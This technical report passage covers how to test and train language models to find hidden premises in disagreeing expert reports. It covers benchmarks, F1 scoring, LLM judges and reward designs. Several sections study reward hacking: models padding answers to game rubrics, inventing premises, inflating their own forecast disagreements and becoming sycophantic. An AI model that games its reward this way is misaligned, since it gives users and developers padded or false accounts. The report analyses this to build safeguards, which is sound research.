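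After Niven and Kao's study, Yu and colleagues checked ReClor for similar shortcuts. They trained five models on the answer options alone, without the passage or question, and ran each one four times. If any model got a question right in all four runs, they labelled the question easy. A model that guessed at random would get only 0.39% of questions right all four times, but 440 of the 1,000 questions turned out to be easy. On the other 560, several of the models given the full text scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Graduate students scored 67% on those questions and 57% on the easy ones.

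In 2026, Ryu and colleagues' model correctly answered 85.4% of ReClor's 500 development questions. Ten graduate students averaged 63% on a sample of the test questions. Small models can therefore often pick out a needed premise from four options, though the 85.4% score combines questions that have shortcuts with those that don't.

### Writing critical questions

A model synthesizing sources has to find the hidden premises itself, not choose from four options. Calvo Figueras and Agerri proposed a more open task in *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) and tested models on it in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025). A model reads an argument and writes the questions that someone should ask before accepting it.

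Suppose a friend says you don't need sunscreen today because they went without it yesterday and were fine. Good critical questions include whether today's weather is like yesterday's and whether your skin is like your friend's. Each question points to a hidden premise, as the critical questions in Walton's schemes do.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected 220 passages from political debates, a radio programme and online discussions, with about 5,000 questions. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled a question useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, and unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to do so. They labelled it invalid if, for example, it would fit any text or criticized an argument that the speaker never made. In a trial of the final guidelines, the chance-corrected agreement between two annotators was 0.54.

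A 2025 competition on this task had 13 submissions, each with three questions for each of 34 passages. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, in which one small model proposed many questions and another selected the most relevant. This resembles the last two steps of the reconstruction procedure described earlier. Calvo Figueras and Agerri separately tested 11 models with a plain prompt. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote useful questions about 57% of the time.

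Useful questions don't always reveal hidden premises. Claude often reused the template "What evidence supports this claim?" and chose the claims well enough to score highly. For A's copper forecast, it might have asked what evidence shows that grid spending is rising. An annotator could fairly call that question useful, but it concerns a claim that A states and wouldn't help uncover the hidden premise about the mines.

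### Deleting a premise and asking for a synthesis

None of these tests requires a model to write a synthesis. Ajjour and colleagues mention a test by Gemechu and colleagues (2025) that may be the most similar to the proposal below. In that test, models identify a missing premise or conclusion in single arguments from seven genres. The proposal extends the idea to sources that disagree.

1. Collect pairs of reports that reach different conclusions and state all their important premises. Experts could write them for the test, or fill the gaps in reports that they have already written.
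2. Delete one premise from each report, after checking with Plumer's test that the argument needs it.
3. Give a model both shortened reports and ask for a synthesis, without mentioning that anything is missing.
4. Check whether the synthesis names the deleted premises, attributes each to the right source and marks it as inferred.

The full version of A's report might be:

> Spending on power grids is rising. The three new mines will open too late to meet the extra demand. I put the chance of a copper deficit next year at about 70%.

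And B's might be:

> Three new mines are due to open in spring, and I expect them to open on schedule. I put the chance of a copper deficit next year at about 31%.

The test removes A's second sentence and B's remark about the schedule. A good synthesis should recover both and explain that the forecasts differ because of the opening dates.

If A's edited report still mentioned "this delay", a model could spot the gap from that phrase without understanding the argument, much as BERT relied on "not". Someone who hasn't seen the originals should try to locate each deletion, and the designers should rewrite any report in which this is easy.

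Some versions of the test should also have a different right answer, so that a model can't do well by always producing a plausible crux.

| Version | What a good synthesis does | Error it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | Reports the opening dates as stated premises | Calling stated premises hidden, or inventing new ones |
| Sources agree, with a premise deleted from each | Reports the agreement, and perhaps the shared premise | Inventing a disagreement |
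| A's premise and conclusion reversed, then the premise deleted | Infers that new mines will cover the extra demand | Guessing from the topic |
| All reasons removed, leaving the topic and conclusions | Says that the reports don't show why they differ | Presenting a guess as a finding |

The reversed version uses Niven and Kao's fix. A still writes that grid spending is rising, but now puts the chance of a deficit at 25%. A model that has only learned that mines tend to open late will be right about the original report and wrong about this one.

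Removing all the reasons from the reports is similar to showing BERT only the candidate premises. If a model names the mines as the cause as often when given only "copper", "70%" and "31%" as when given the full reports, the main test measures what the model had already learned about copper.

To test whether a premise explains the disagreement, the experts can estimate in advance, for each of their premises, what they would conclude if it were false. If A's estimate would drop from 70% to 20% on learning that the mines will open on time, but only to 65% on learning that grid spending will slow, then a synthesis should put the mines first. For forecasts about public events, market prices provide an outside check, as in CruxBench. A measure like ConflictScore can't replace either check because it doesn't measure whether a synthesis explains a conflict.

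Even a good score would not guarantee good results on ordinary reports, because experts can only write down premises they are aware of, and the ones they never notice may be harder for a model to infer. The test reports also need to be new, because a model trained on the full version of a published report might reproduce the removed sentence from memory instead of inferring it.

### Scoring the answers

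Suppose the test deletes 20 premises in all. One model lists 30 hidden premises across its syntheses, and 14 of them match deleted ones. Another lists 60, of which 17 match. Recall is the share of deleted premises that a model found, and precision is the share of its listed premises that match. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is the same as twice the number of matches divided by the number deleted plus the number listed.

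| | Shorter list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Premises listed | 30 | 60 |
| Matches | 14 | 17 |
| Recall | 14/20 = 70% | 17/20 = 85% |
| Precision | 14/30 = 47% | 17/60 = 28% |
| F1 | 28/50 = 0.56 | 34/80 = 0.43 |

The longer list scores higher on recall alone. Adding a premise can never lower recall, so a model graded only on recall would do best by listing every premise it could think of. Readers of the longer list would have to search through 43 wrong suggestions to find the 17 right ones.

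Adding a premise raises the expected F1 only if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1. For the shorter list, that threshold is 28%. Only three of the 30 extra premises on the longer list (10%) matched, so adding them lowered the F1.

Precision can understate a model's performance, though, because a report may have hidden premises that its expert writers missed, in addition to those that were deleted. If reviewers found that six of the 16 unmatched premises on the shorter list were really needed, precision would rise from 47% to 67%, and F1 to 0.68. Reviewers should therefore examine the unmatched premises of every model in the comparison before counting them as errors.

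Twenty deletions are also too few to compare models reliably. With 14 matches out of 20, the true recall could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. With 140 out of 200, the range narrows to 63–76%.

### Exact answer keys

An answer key works for multiple-choice questions, where a program only has to compare letters, but it fails when people or models write premises in their own words. *A Comparative Study on Collecting High-Quality Implicit Reasonings at a Large-scale* (2021) describes an earlier attempt in which crowd workers filled the gaps in arguments, and both the wording and the number of premises varied widely.

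*LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) presents a way to match free text to a list of reference facts. In one of the paper's examples, a program that counts shared words would miss a mention of the film director Federico Fellini because the answer calls him "Il Maestro". The same program might give credit for Ingmar Bergman when the answer mentions only a younger Bergman. Giving the answer and the list to an LLM judge in one long prompt can also fail, because the judge sometimes matches a reference fact to itself instead of to something in the answer.

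The method splits both texts into statements that make sense on their own. For each reference fact, it selects a few likely matches, first by wording and then by meaning. A language model then checks whether one of these matches, or several together, imply the reference fact.

Matching hidden premises requires a stricter rule than one-way implication. "No new mine anywhere will open next year" implies that the three new mines won't open in time, so LongRecall's rule would count it as a match, even though it badly overstates A's view. A full match should require each statement to imply the other. A weaker premise, such as "new mines will not cover the added demand", should get at least partial credit, since it may be all that the shortened report supports.

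### LLM judges

Language models are cheap enough to grade thousands of premises, but their accuracy depends on what they have to compare. Calvo Figueras and Agerri tried two methods of grading critical questions. In one, LLM judges read the passage and labeled each question useful, unhelpful or invalid. Their agreement with human labels never exceeded 0.1, barely better than chance, and changing the prompts, adding examples and training the judges for the task made little difference.

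In the other, the judge only had to find a question with the same meaning on a list that people had already labelled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement with human matching was 0.57, but fell to 0.28 when people also labelled the questions that had no match on the list. Adding the shared task's 1,326 questions to the list raised this to 0.41. A simple measure of sentence similarity did slightly better, at 0.48, and costs much less to run.

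These judges are from 2024, and current models are probably better. The human check of GAAR's judge was also more encouraging, although choosing the better of two reconstructions may be easier than grading one alone. Still, the gap between the two methods is a good reason to give a judge the deleted sentence and ask only whether a listed premise means the same thing.

Using several judges helps less than it might seem. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) studied six LLM judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that had graded 4,000 responses from a debating competition. The judges agreed most with others from the same model family. The average correlation was 0.844 between the two Claude models' scores and 0.772 between the two GPT models' scores.

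In one debate, the system was supposed to challenge a user who said that the Earth is round, but it also argued that the Earth is round. Human annotators failed the response on all four of the competition's criteria, while all six judges passed it on all four.

The competition also graded the judges. Their average F1 ranged from 0.51 to 0.64, while a baseline that passed every response scored 0.67. They did worst on the criterion called Quality, which in the philosophy of language means saying only what is true and well supported. The annotators found that 24% of all responses met this criterion, but only 15% to 18% of those that a judge passed did. Agreement among the judges did not reveal this gap, some of which may have arisen because the judges and annotators understood the criteria differently.

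A developer should therefore count two judges from the same family as little more than one, and avoid using a judge from the same family as the model being tested. Judges from different companies are better, but they can also share mistakes, as the debate about the Earth shows. The only way to find out whether they do is to have people grade a sample of the same answers.

### Outside experts

Human graders are slower, and they disagree as well. Agreement of about 0.5 seems typical for this kind of work, both for Pastor and Oostdijk's tweets and for critical questions. At least two people should grade each premise independently, without knowing which model wrote it, and the results should include how often they differed.

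Habernal and colleagues' results suggest recruiting graders trained in reasoning. People with more of that training did better at choosing premises, but people who knew more about the topic didn't. The items were about everyday controversies, though, and someone grading premises about copper might need to know that a mine can take months to reach full production. A good panel would therefore include both a logician and a market analyst.

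Outside experts can work out from the text whether an argument needs a premise, but they can only guess whether the author would accept it.

### The authors of the sources

Authors can say directly whether they accept a premise, and the deletion test shows this in some cases. Since A wrote the deleted sentence, a model that recovers it has found a premise that A accepts. Authors are still needed to check premises that don't match the deleted sentence, and to check ordinary reports, where nobody has deleted anything.

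Authors are biased judges of their own premises. An author may reject a necessary premise because it makes the argument look weak, or accept a flattering one they never considered. Asking A "Did you assume that the mines would be late?" invites both errors. It is better to ask A to list the report's assumptions before seeing the model's list, and then to ask two separate questions about each premise the model listed: "Do you believe this?" and "What would your forecast be if it were false?"

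Decoys can show how informative A's answers are. Suppose a third of the premises A reviews were reconstructed from other analysts' forecasts. If A accepts most of those too, then A's approval of the rest is weak evidence that the model found A's premises.

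## Training a model to surface premises

A strong model may need only good prompts to do all this. Training is more useful when a model keeps skipping steps in its instructions, or when a smaller, cheaper model has to write thousands of syntheses. Existing experiments each cover only part of the task, and the most direct evidence comes from those that train models to reconstruct single arguments.

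### Fine-tuning on reconstructed arguments

In March 2026, Ryu and colleagues released Arguinas, the set of 3,175 arguments they had reconstructed with the GAAR engine. The average argument has 269 words and about eight premises. The arguments come from debating handbooks, the website Procon.org, a New York Times opinion column, a collection of persuasive texts from Anthropic, and language models.

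Each model followed one of two training schedules. In the first, a model that had only been pretrained learned to reconstruct arguments and then trained on a test task, such as judging whether a legal argument is correct. In the second, a model that could already follow instructions learned to reconstruct arguments and was tested without further training.

The first schedule was compared with several baselines. One model trained only on the test task. Others trained first on the bare text of the arguments, on free-form analyses by a larger model, or on one of two older reconstruction datasets, EntailmentBank and AAAC. All of them trained for the same number of steps. The table shows three of the seven tasks for Qwen3-8B-Base, an eight-billion-parameter model.

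| First stage of training | Legal arguments | Implicit premises | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.70 | 91.67 | 84.48 |
| Bare arguments | 57.89 | 88.57 | 83.70 |
| Free-form analyses | 56.36 | 89.86 | 84.30 |
| EntailmentBank | 61.24 | 90.63 | 84.05 |
| AAAC | 61.63 | 90.68 | 84.70 |
| Arguinas | 62.87 | 92.63 | 85.43 |

The gain on legal arguments is large, but training on AAAC's artificial arguments produced most of it too, so practice at any kind of reconstruction seems to help. Arguinas leads AAAC by only about one of the 98 legal questions. On implicit premises, the task closest to this report's subject, the gain over training without a first stage is about four items out of 444, and the wording of those items may give some answers away, as Niven and Kao found. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, gained more, with 4.2 points on implicit premises and 11.3 on legal arguments.

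Results from the second schedule were mixed. Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved from 71.68 to 73.76 on implicit premises but fell from 65.42 to 61.75 on legal arguments. Before this training, it scored higher on legal arguments than Qwen3-8B-Base did after both stages. The older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on all three tasks in the table, by 1.5 to 4.3 points. A developer who starts with a good instruction-following model therefore has less to gain from this kind of training and may see scores fall on some tasks.

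The trained Qwen3-8B-Base learned to write logically valid reconstructions better than it learned to follow the author. Its reconstructions were valid 95.0% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B without reasoning. But an LLM judge found the ordinary model's version more faithful in 64.0% of the pairs that it didn't call a tie. This may be partly because the judge's instructions favour reconstructions that leave an author's gaps open. That can't be the full explanation, because GAAR's own reconstructions also fill the gaps, and the judge still found them more faithful than the trained model's in 60.5% of the pairs that weren't ties.

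Ryu and colleagues also tested which parts of the data helped:

- Fallacious arguments lowered the results, so they left these out of the main training.
- Arguments by people helped more than arguments by language models, though an even mix did almost as well as human writing alone.
- Arguments of more than 290 words, or with nine or more premises, lowered the results.
- Arguments with many implicit premises helped most on the implicit-premise task, and arguments with few helped most on ReClor.
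- Less faithful reconstructions of the same kind of argument produced smaller gains.

The finding about length probably doesn't apply to expert reports. Long training examples matched the test arguments poorly because most of those arguments were short. Someone training a model to read twenty-page forecasts would need long examples.

All of this concerns single arguments. None of the seven tasks gives a model two sources that disagree, and none asks for a synthesis.

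### Why one reference answer is a poor target

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to reproduce the exact text of a reference answer, which is a problem when several answers are good. Suppose the reference answer for Analyst A is "The new mines will not cover the added demand." One model gives this sentence a 45% probability, an equally faithful wording 45%, and an answer that invents a strike 10%. A second model gives the reference 45% and the answer with the invented strike 55%. Fine-tuning scores the two models the same because it counts only the probability of the reference.

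Ryu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest reinforcement learning instead, which would reward a model for any faithful reconstruction. They left it for later because it needs a sufficiently reliable evaluator. Their own judge is good enough for most comparisons of finished systems, but it is riskier as a reward because training reinforces whatever scores well, including answers that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

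### Rewarding the recovery of a deleted premise

The deletion test is one way to avoid relying on an unreliable evaluator, because the deleted premises are known. The reward for a synthesis is the F1 score between the hidden premises it lists and the deleted ones.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the model write several answers to the same prompt. It then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Four syntheses of the copper reports might score as follows.

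| Synthesis | Premises listed | Matches | F1 | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both deleted premises | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | +0.48 |
| One deleted premise | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | +0.15 |
| Both, plus six trivial ones | 8 | 2 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Hedged, with no premises | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.52 |

With recall as the reward, the first and third syntheses would tie.

Using this reward for expert reports is only a proposal, but a similar one has worked on mathematics and logic problems. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, took complete problems, mapped how each solution depends on the given facts, and removed or altered one fact that the solution needs. A language model then rewrote the problem so that it still looked complete. They produced 120,000 such problems. Suppose one of them gives the rate at which a pump fills a tank, 5 litres a minute, but not the size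 of the tank, and asks how long filling takes. The rewards would be:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks how large the tank is | 1.0 |
| Answers V/5 minutes, where V is the volume in litres | 0.6 |
| Says that the problem can't be solved as stated | 0.3 |
| Assumes 100 litres, says so, and answers 20 minutes | −0.3 |
| Answers 20 minutes | −1.0 |

Qwen3-8B scored 22.81 on a test of this behaviour after a short round of fine-tuning. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct final answers to complete problems, lowered the score to 8.66, whereas the new reward raised it to 51.73. Prompting the model to express its uncertainty gave a score of only 9.58. The judge used the same five categories as the reward, which probably inflates the new reward's score.

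The scale would need changes for a synthesis. A model summarizing published reports usually can't ask the analysts questions, so the highest reward should go to a conditional answer, such as "a deficit is likely if the mines are late and unlikely if they open on time." The scale also shouldn't penalize every explicit assumption, because a synthesis should include inferred premises, labelled as such.

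### Lessons from training for several viewpoints

A related line of work trains models to present the range of reasonable views on a question. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, first fine-tuned small models on 16,000 examples and then used GRPO. The reward has two main parts. Coverage is the share of reference viewpoints that an answer matches, and uniqueness is the share of its own viewpoints that remain after merging near-duplicates. Coverage has five times the weight:

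reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness

If an answer gives six viewpoints, two of which are near-duplicates of each other, and matches four of five references, its coverage is 4/5 and its uniqueness is 5/6. It earns 1.2 for coverage and 0.25 for uniqueness, for a total reward of 1.45. The actual training awarded these amounts in steps and added up to 0.2 for correct formatting.

The training worked well by its own measure, the average match with the reference viewpoints. Qwen2.5-3B scored 46.7 after training, up from 27.2 with a prompt that asked for several viewpoints. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with such a prompt. On a separate benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the best trained model.

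Accurate matching was essential. At first, one viewpoint in an answer could match several references, or several viewpoints could match the same reference, often because they shared words with the question. Fu and colleagues then required one-to-one matches and trained the similarity model for the task. On questions with five reference viewpoints, the score was 54.6 with both changes, 39.4 without one-to-one matching, and 30.1 with neither. A developer who rewards recovered premises should expect to spend as much effort on the matching as on the training.

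This reward can't simply replace F1, though. An invented viewpoint that differs from the others doesn't lower uniqueness, so a model could add any number of them. An answer that only hedges could also get full marks.

### Rewarding a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria with weights. An LLM judge scores each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, the judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. A rubric for the copper synthesis might work like this:

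| Criterion | Weight | Short synthesis | Padded synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the opening date as the crux | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Marks A's premise as inferred | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives a conclusion for late and for on-time mines | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lists no premise that the arguments don't need | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The padded synthesis could list ten invented premises and still get the same score as a short one whose only flaw is leaving out a conditional figure. If the last weight were raised from 1 to 5, the padded synthesis would score 0.64 and the short one 0.93.

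Rubrics of this kind are now commonly used to train models to write research reports. In *RubricEM*, Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a model to plan its reports with rubrics and then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting eight-billion-parameter model outperformed larger open models on four benchmarks of long reports. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adds smaller rewards for good citations, correct format and sufficient searching. The citation reward would suit a synthesis, which should quote the passage behind each premise. Using a rubric to reward a model for surfacing hidden premises is still a proposal.

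Training a model against a rubric can teach it to pad its answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that beat the original under its rubric but lost when similar judges compared whole answers without one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the figures. The judge using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. The likely cause is that the rubric put 90.2% of its weight on what an answer should include and very little on what it should leave out.

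A model that writes grading criteria from the question alone can omit something essential, and *RubricArmor* (2026) describes cases where this let a poor answer earn full reward. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model research the question before writing the criteria, and reports competitive results with only 1,000 to 3,000 training examples. For a synthesis, the experts who wrote the reports could supply the criteria, since they know which premises matter.

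Judges don't always keep to the rubric either. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) examined 52 errors by three older models and found that the most common was grading a report on qualities that the reference rubric didn't mention. An easy precaution, from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to find a template that satisfies every criterion. But this doesn't add missing criteria, so the rubric still needs items that penalize invented and trivial premises.

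### Rewarding cruxes found by comparison

A third reward works without a human answer key. A model reads the two copper reports and forecasts the market nine times, and another model compares the forecasts in pairs, as Reber and colleagues did for basketball games. A synthesis gets a higher reward when it names questions on which many pairs differ.

Suppose five of the nine forecasts expect the mines to be late and four don't. Then 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of forecasts differ on the mines. If the forecasts split seven to two on grid demand and eight to one on a strike, 14 pairs differ on demand and 8 on the strike, for a total of 42 differences. Naming only the mines would earn 20/42, or 0.48. Naming the mines and demand would earn 0.81, and naming only the strike would earn 0.19. Like the deletion reward, this reward would need a penalty for questions that match none of the three.

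Reber and colleagues used such comparisons to study forecasts, and using them as a reward is still a proposal. Cost is one obstacle. The number of distinct cruxes per basketball game rose from about 4 with two forecasts to 28 with nine, and showed no sign of levelling off. Comparing five of the nine forecasts revealed only 61% of the cruxes found by comparing all nine. Using fewer forecasts would save money, but a synthesis might then get no reward for a good crux that the sample missed.

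A more basic problem is that the reward measures what divides the model's forecasts, which may not be what divides the experts. If all nine forecasts had the mines opening late, no pair would differ on the opening date, and a synthesis that correctly named that date as the crux would get no reward. The forecasts should at least come from a separate model that doesn't change during training. Otherwise, the model being trained could raise its reward by making its own forecasts differ on questions that are easy to name. This reward is probably most useful for suggesting cruxes for people to check.

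### Rewarding value of information

The fourth reward is larger when the answer to a proposed question moves a forecast further. With a prediction market on the copper deficit, the calculation would use the KL divergence from CruxBench. If the price rises from 50% to 70% on news that the mines are late, a question about the opening date earns

0.7 log₂ (0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log₂ (0.3/0.5) = 0.119 bits

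A question whose answer moves the price only from 50% to 52% scores 0.001 bits. A question too vague for anyone to settle, such as whether mining will go badly, scores zero. Dai and colleagues count these vague questions instead of leaving them out so that a model can't benefit from vagueness.

They also considered using the fall in entropy as the score. Over many questions, it has the same average as KL divergence, but it can be negative for a single question. If news moved the price from 70% to 50%, traders would have learned a good deal, but the score would be −0.119 bits because they would be less certain than before. KL divergence gives 0.126 bits. KL divergence is also usually less noisy when prices change by small or moderate amounts, so training needs fewer examples.

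CruxBench is a benchmark, and using its score to train models is only a proposal. Noise in the score would be a serious problem, since even the best model's questions scored only slightly above random timing. Waiting for future events is also slow, and a model may already know how past events turned out.

For a synthesis, it would be better to reward the model for the share of the disagreement that settling the premise it names would remove. The experts who write the training reports can state in advance what they would conclude if the mines were late or on time. In the original copper example, knowing the opening date closes the whole gap, so naming it would earn 1. In the second version, where the analysts also disagree about something else, knowing the date closes only five to eight of 39 points, so naming it would earn 0.13 to 0.21. This reward would encourage the model to keep looking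 for the rest of the explanation. It depends on the experts' guesses about how they would react, but those are probably better than a model's guesses.

### How training goes wrong

A reward is always an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true quality of an answer plus the judge's biases, such as scoring long answers higher, plus noise. Training goes wrong when the biases raise the score.

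Long lists of trivial premises are the easiest failure to predict. When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward, answers kept growing after about 20 training steps, as the model padded them to gain coverage. With the reward, their length stabilized. A developer can detect padding by plotting the number of premises per synthesis alongside precision and checking whether the number rises while precision falls.

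Invented premises are harder to notice because they can sound reasonable. Repeated revision may also introduce them. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) trained a model to edit rude or unclear arguments. An edit counted only if it stayed close to the original meaning, read fluently and resembled the way people edit. Over 11 rounds of revision, each edit stayed close to the sentence it changed, but the whole argument's similarity to the original fell by 0.243 on a scale where 1 is identical. Human raters, asked about overall quality, still ranked the final version first in 82% of comparisons.

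A model that revises its reconstruction of A's forecast several times could drift in the same way, from "the new mines will not cover the added demand" to "mining companies always miss their deadlines". Each version should therefore be checked against A's own text. Testing the model on reports with all the reasons removed will reveal the problem, because any hidden premises it still names must be invented. Asking readers which version they prefer won't reveal it.

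The same experiment shows why it can help to make fidelity a condition for reward instead of one more item in an average. When the reward covered only appropriate tone, the share of arguments that a classifier accepted rose from 40% to 90%, but the share of edits that met all three conditions fell from 54% to 32%. When the reward included the conditions, the share of edits that met them rose to 67%, but only 42% of the arguments passed for tone after one round. Without the conditions, the model improved tone mostly by rewriting what people had said. For premises, the equivalent would be to give no credit for a premise that misstates its source, however well it explains the disagreement.

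A model may also learn to find disagreement where there is none. If every pair of reports in the training data has a crux, the model can do well in training by always naming one, and may then do so even when two analysts agree. Examples in a prompt can cause a similar error without any training. In an October 2026 study of moral dilemmas, four curated examples led a small model to call 32 of 587 clear cases irresolvable, up from 5. An increase in reported cruxes on pairs of sources that agree is a sign of this problem.

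Early in training, models often become unwilling to draw conclusions. When Tong and colleagues trained their models, refusals to answer rose quickly, and the more useful responses, asking questions and giving conditional answers, came later. Stopping too soon would have left a model that mostly declined to answer. Too many problems with a missing premise can also do harm. When their share of the training data rose from 30% to 50%, accuracy on ordinary school mathematics fell from 90.14% to 82.10%, perhaps because the model now doubted complete problems. For synthesis, developers can test whether a model has learned to hedge by giving it disagreements in which the evidence clearly favours one side and checking whether it declines to say so more often than the original model did.

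### Decisive but pliable

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, October 2026) tested whether rewarding good arguments prevents hedging. The study took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to check that no action could satisfy both of the conflicting duties. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical viewpoint. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and the arguments it preferred earned more reward.

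| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, but its judgment did not improve. Its answers used "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer concessions and reasons. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to adopt the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt. That would be a serious fault in a synthesis, where the model has to identify what A and B take for granted. Such a model might accept that the mines "open in spring" because B wrote it.

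Checking whether an answer stays the same when the order changes is otherwise a useful test, but it would have made this model look better after training. The judge got worse along with the model. It failed to choose consistently in 33.5% of pairs of human-written arguments before training and 47.3% afterwards. When it did choose, it agreed with people about as often as before. The results come from one small model and one full run per setup, but two variants of the training showed the same split between consistency and judgement. These results are a good reason to keep the judge separate from the model in training and to reward correct premises instead of persuasive prose.

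### A training plan

The following plan combines the parts that have worked in similar tasks. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the numbers are starting points.

1. Collect the data. A few thousand pairs of expert reports should be enough for a first attempt, since Arguinas has about 3,000 arguments and one of the rubric methods used 1,000 to 3,000 examples. Experts write or complete the reports, state what they would conclude if each premise were false, and mark which premises to delete. About a third of the pairs should be controls: sources that agree, reports with nothing deleted, reports with no reasons, and disagreements that the evidence settles. All reports by the same author or about the same event should go into either training or testing, never both.

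2. Fine-tune first. The model learns to reconstruct single arguments, from Arguinas and from human-written sets such as the political tweets of Pastor and Oostdijk, and then to write syntheses. Each example should have several acceptable reconstructions where possible. This stage can be short, because its purpose is to teach the format and give reinforcement learning a reasonable start. Tong and colleagues found that their model learned faster and finished higher with such a stage than without it.

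3. Set the reward. Most of it should come from F1 on the deleted premises, with a smaller part for the share of the disagreement that the named crux would remove. A premise that misstates its source earns nothing and counts as a wrong entry. F1 is undefined when the experts deleted nothing and the model lists nothing, so the reward for that case has to be set by hand, at 1 for listing no hidden premises and 0 for listing any. When the evidence settles a dispute, the model should also earn credit for saying which side it favours.

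4. Run the controls. At regular intervals, people and a judge from another company's model family grade syntheses of reports that the model has never seen. They track precision, cruxes reported where sources agree, premises invented for reports without reasons, and failures to conclude. They also compare whole syntheses from the trained and original models without a rubric. If the model has other uses, ordinary tasks should make up most of the training. Tong and colleagues kept about 70% of their problems complete.

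5. Decide in advance when to stop. Training ends when F1 on the unseen reports falls at two checks in a row, or when any control gets worse by more than a set amount, even if the training reward is still rising. The developer then goes back to the best earlier version.

An invented run shows how the stopping rule works:

| Training step | Training reward | F1 on unseen reports | Premises per synthesis | False cruxes when sources agree |
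|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 4 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 4 | 6% |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 5 | 7% |
| 300 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 8 | 15% |
| 400 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 12 | 24% |

A developer who looked only at the training reward would choose the version from step 400. By then, the model lists more than twice as many premises as at step 200 and reports a false crux in nearly a quarter of the cases where the sources agree. If the developer set a limit of five percentage points on the rise in this false-crux rate, training would stop at step 300 and the developer would keep the version from step 200.
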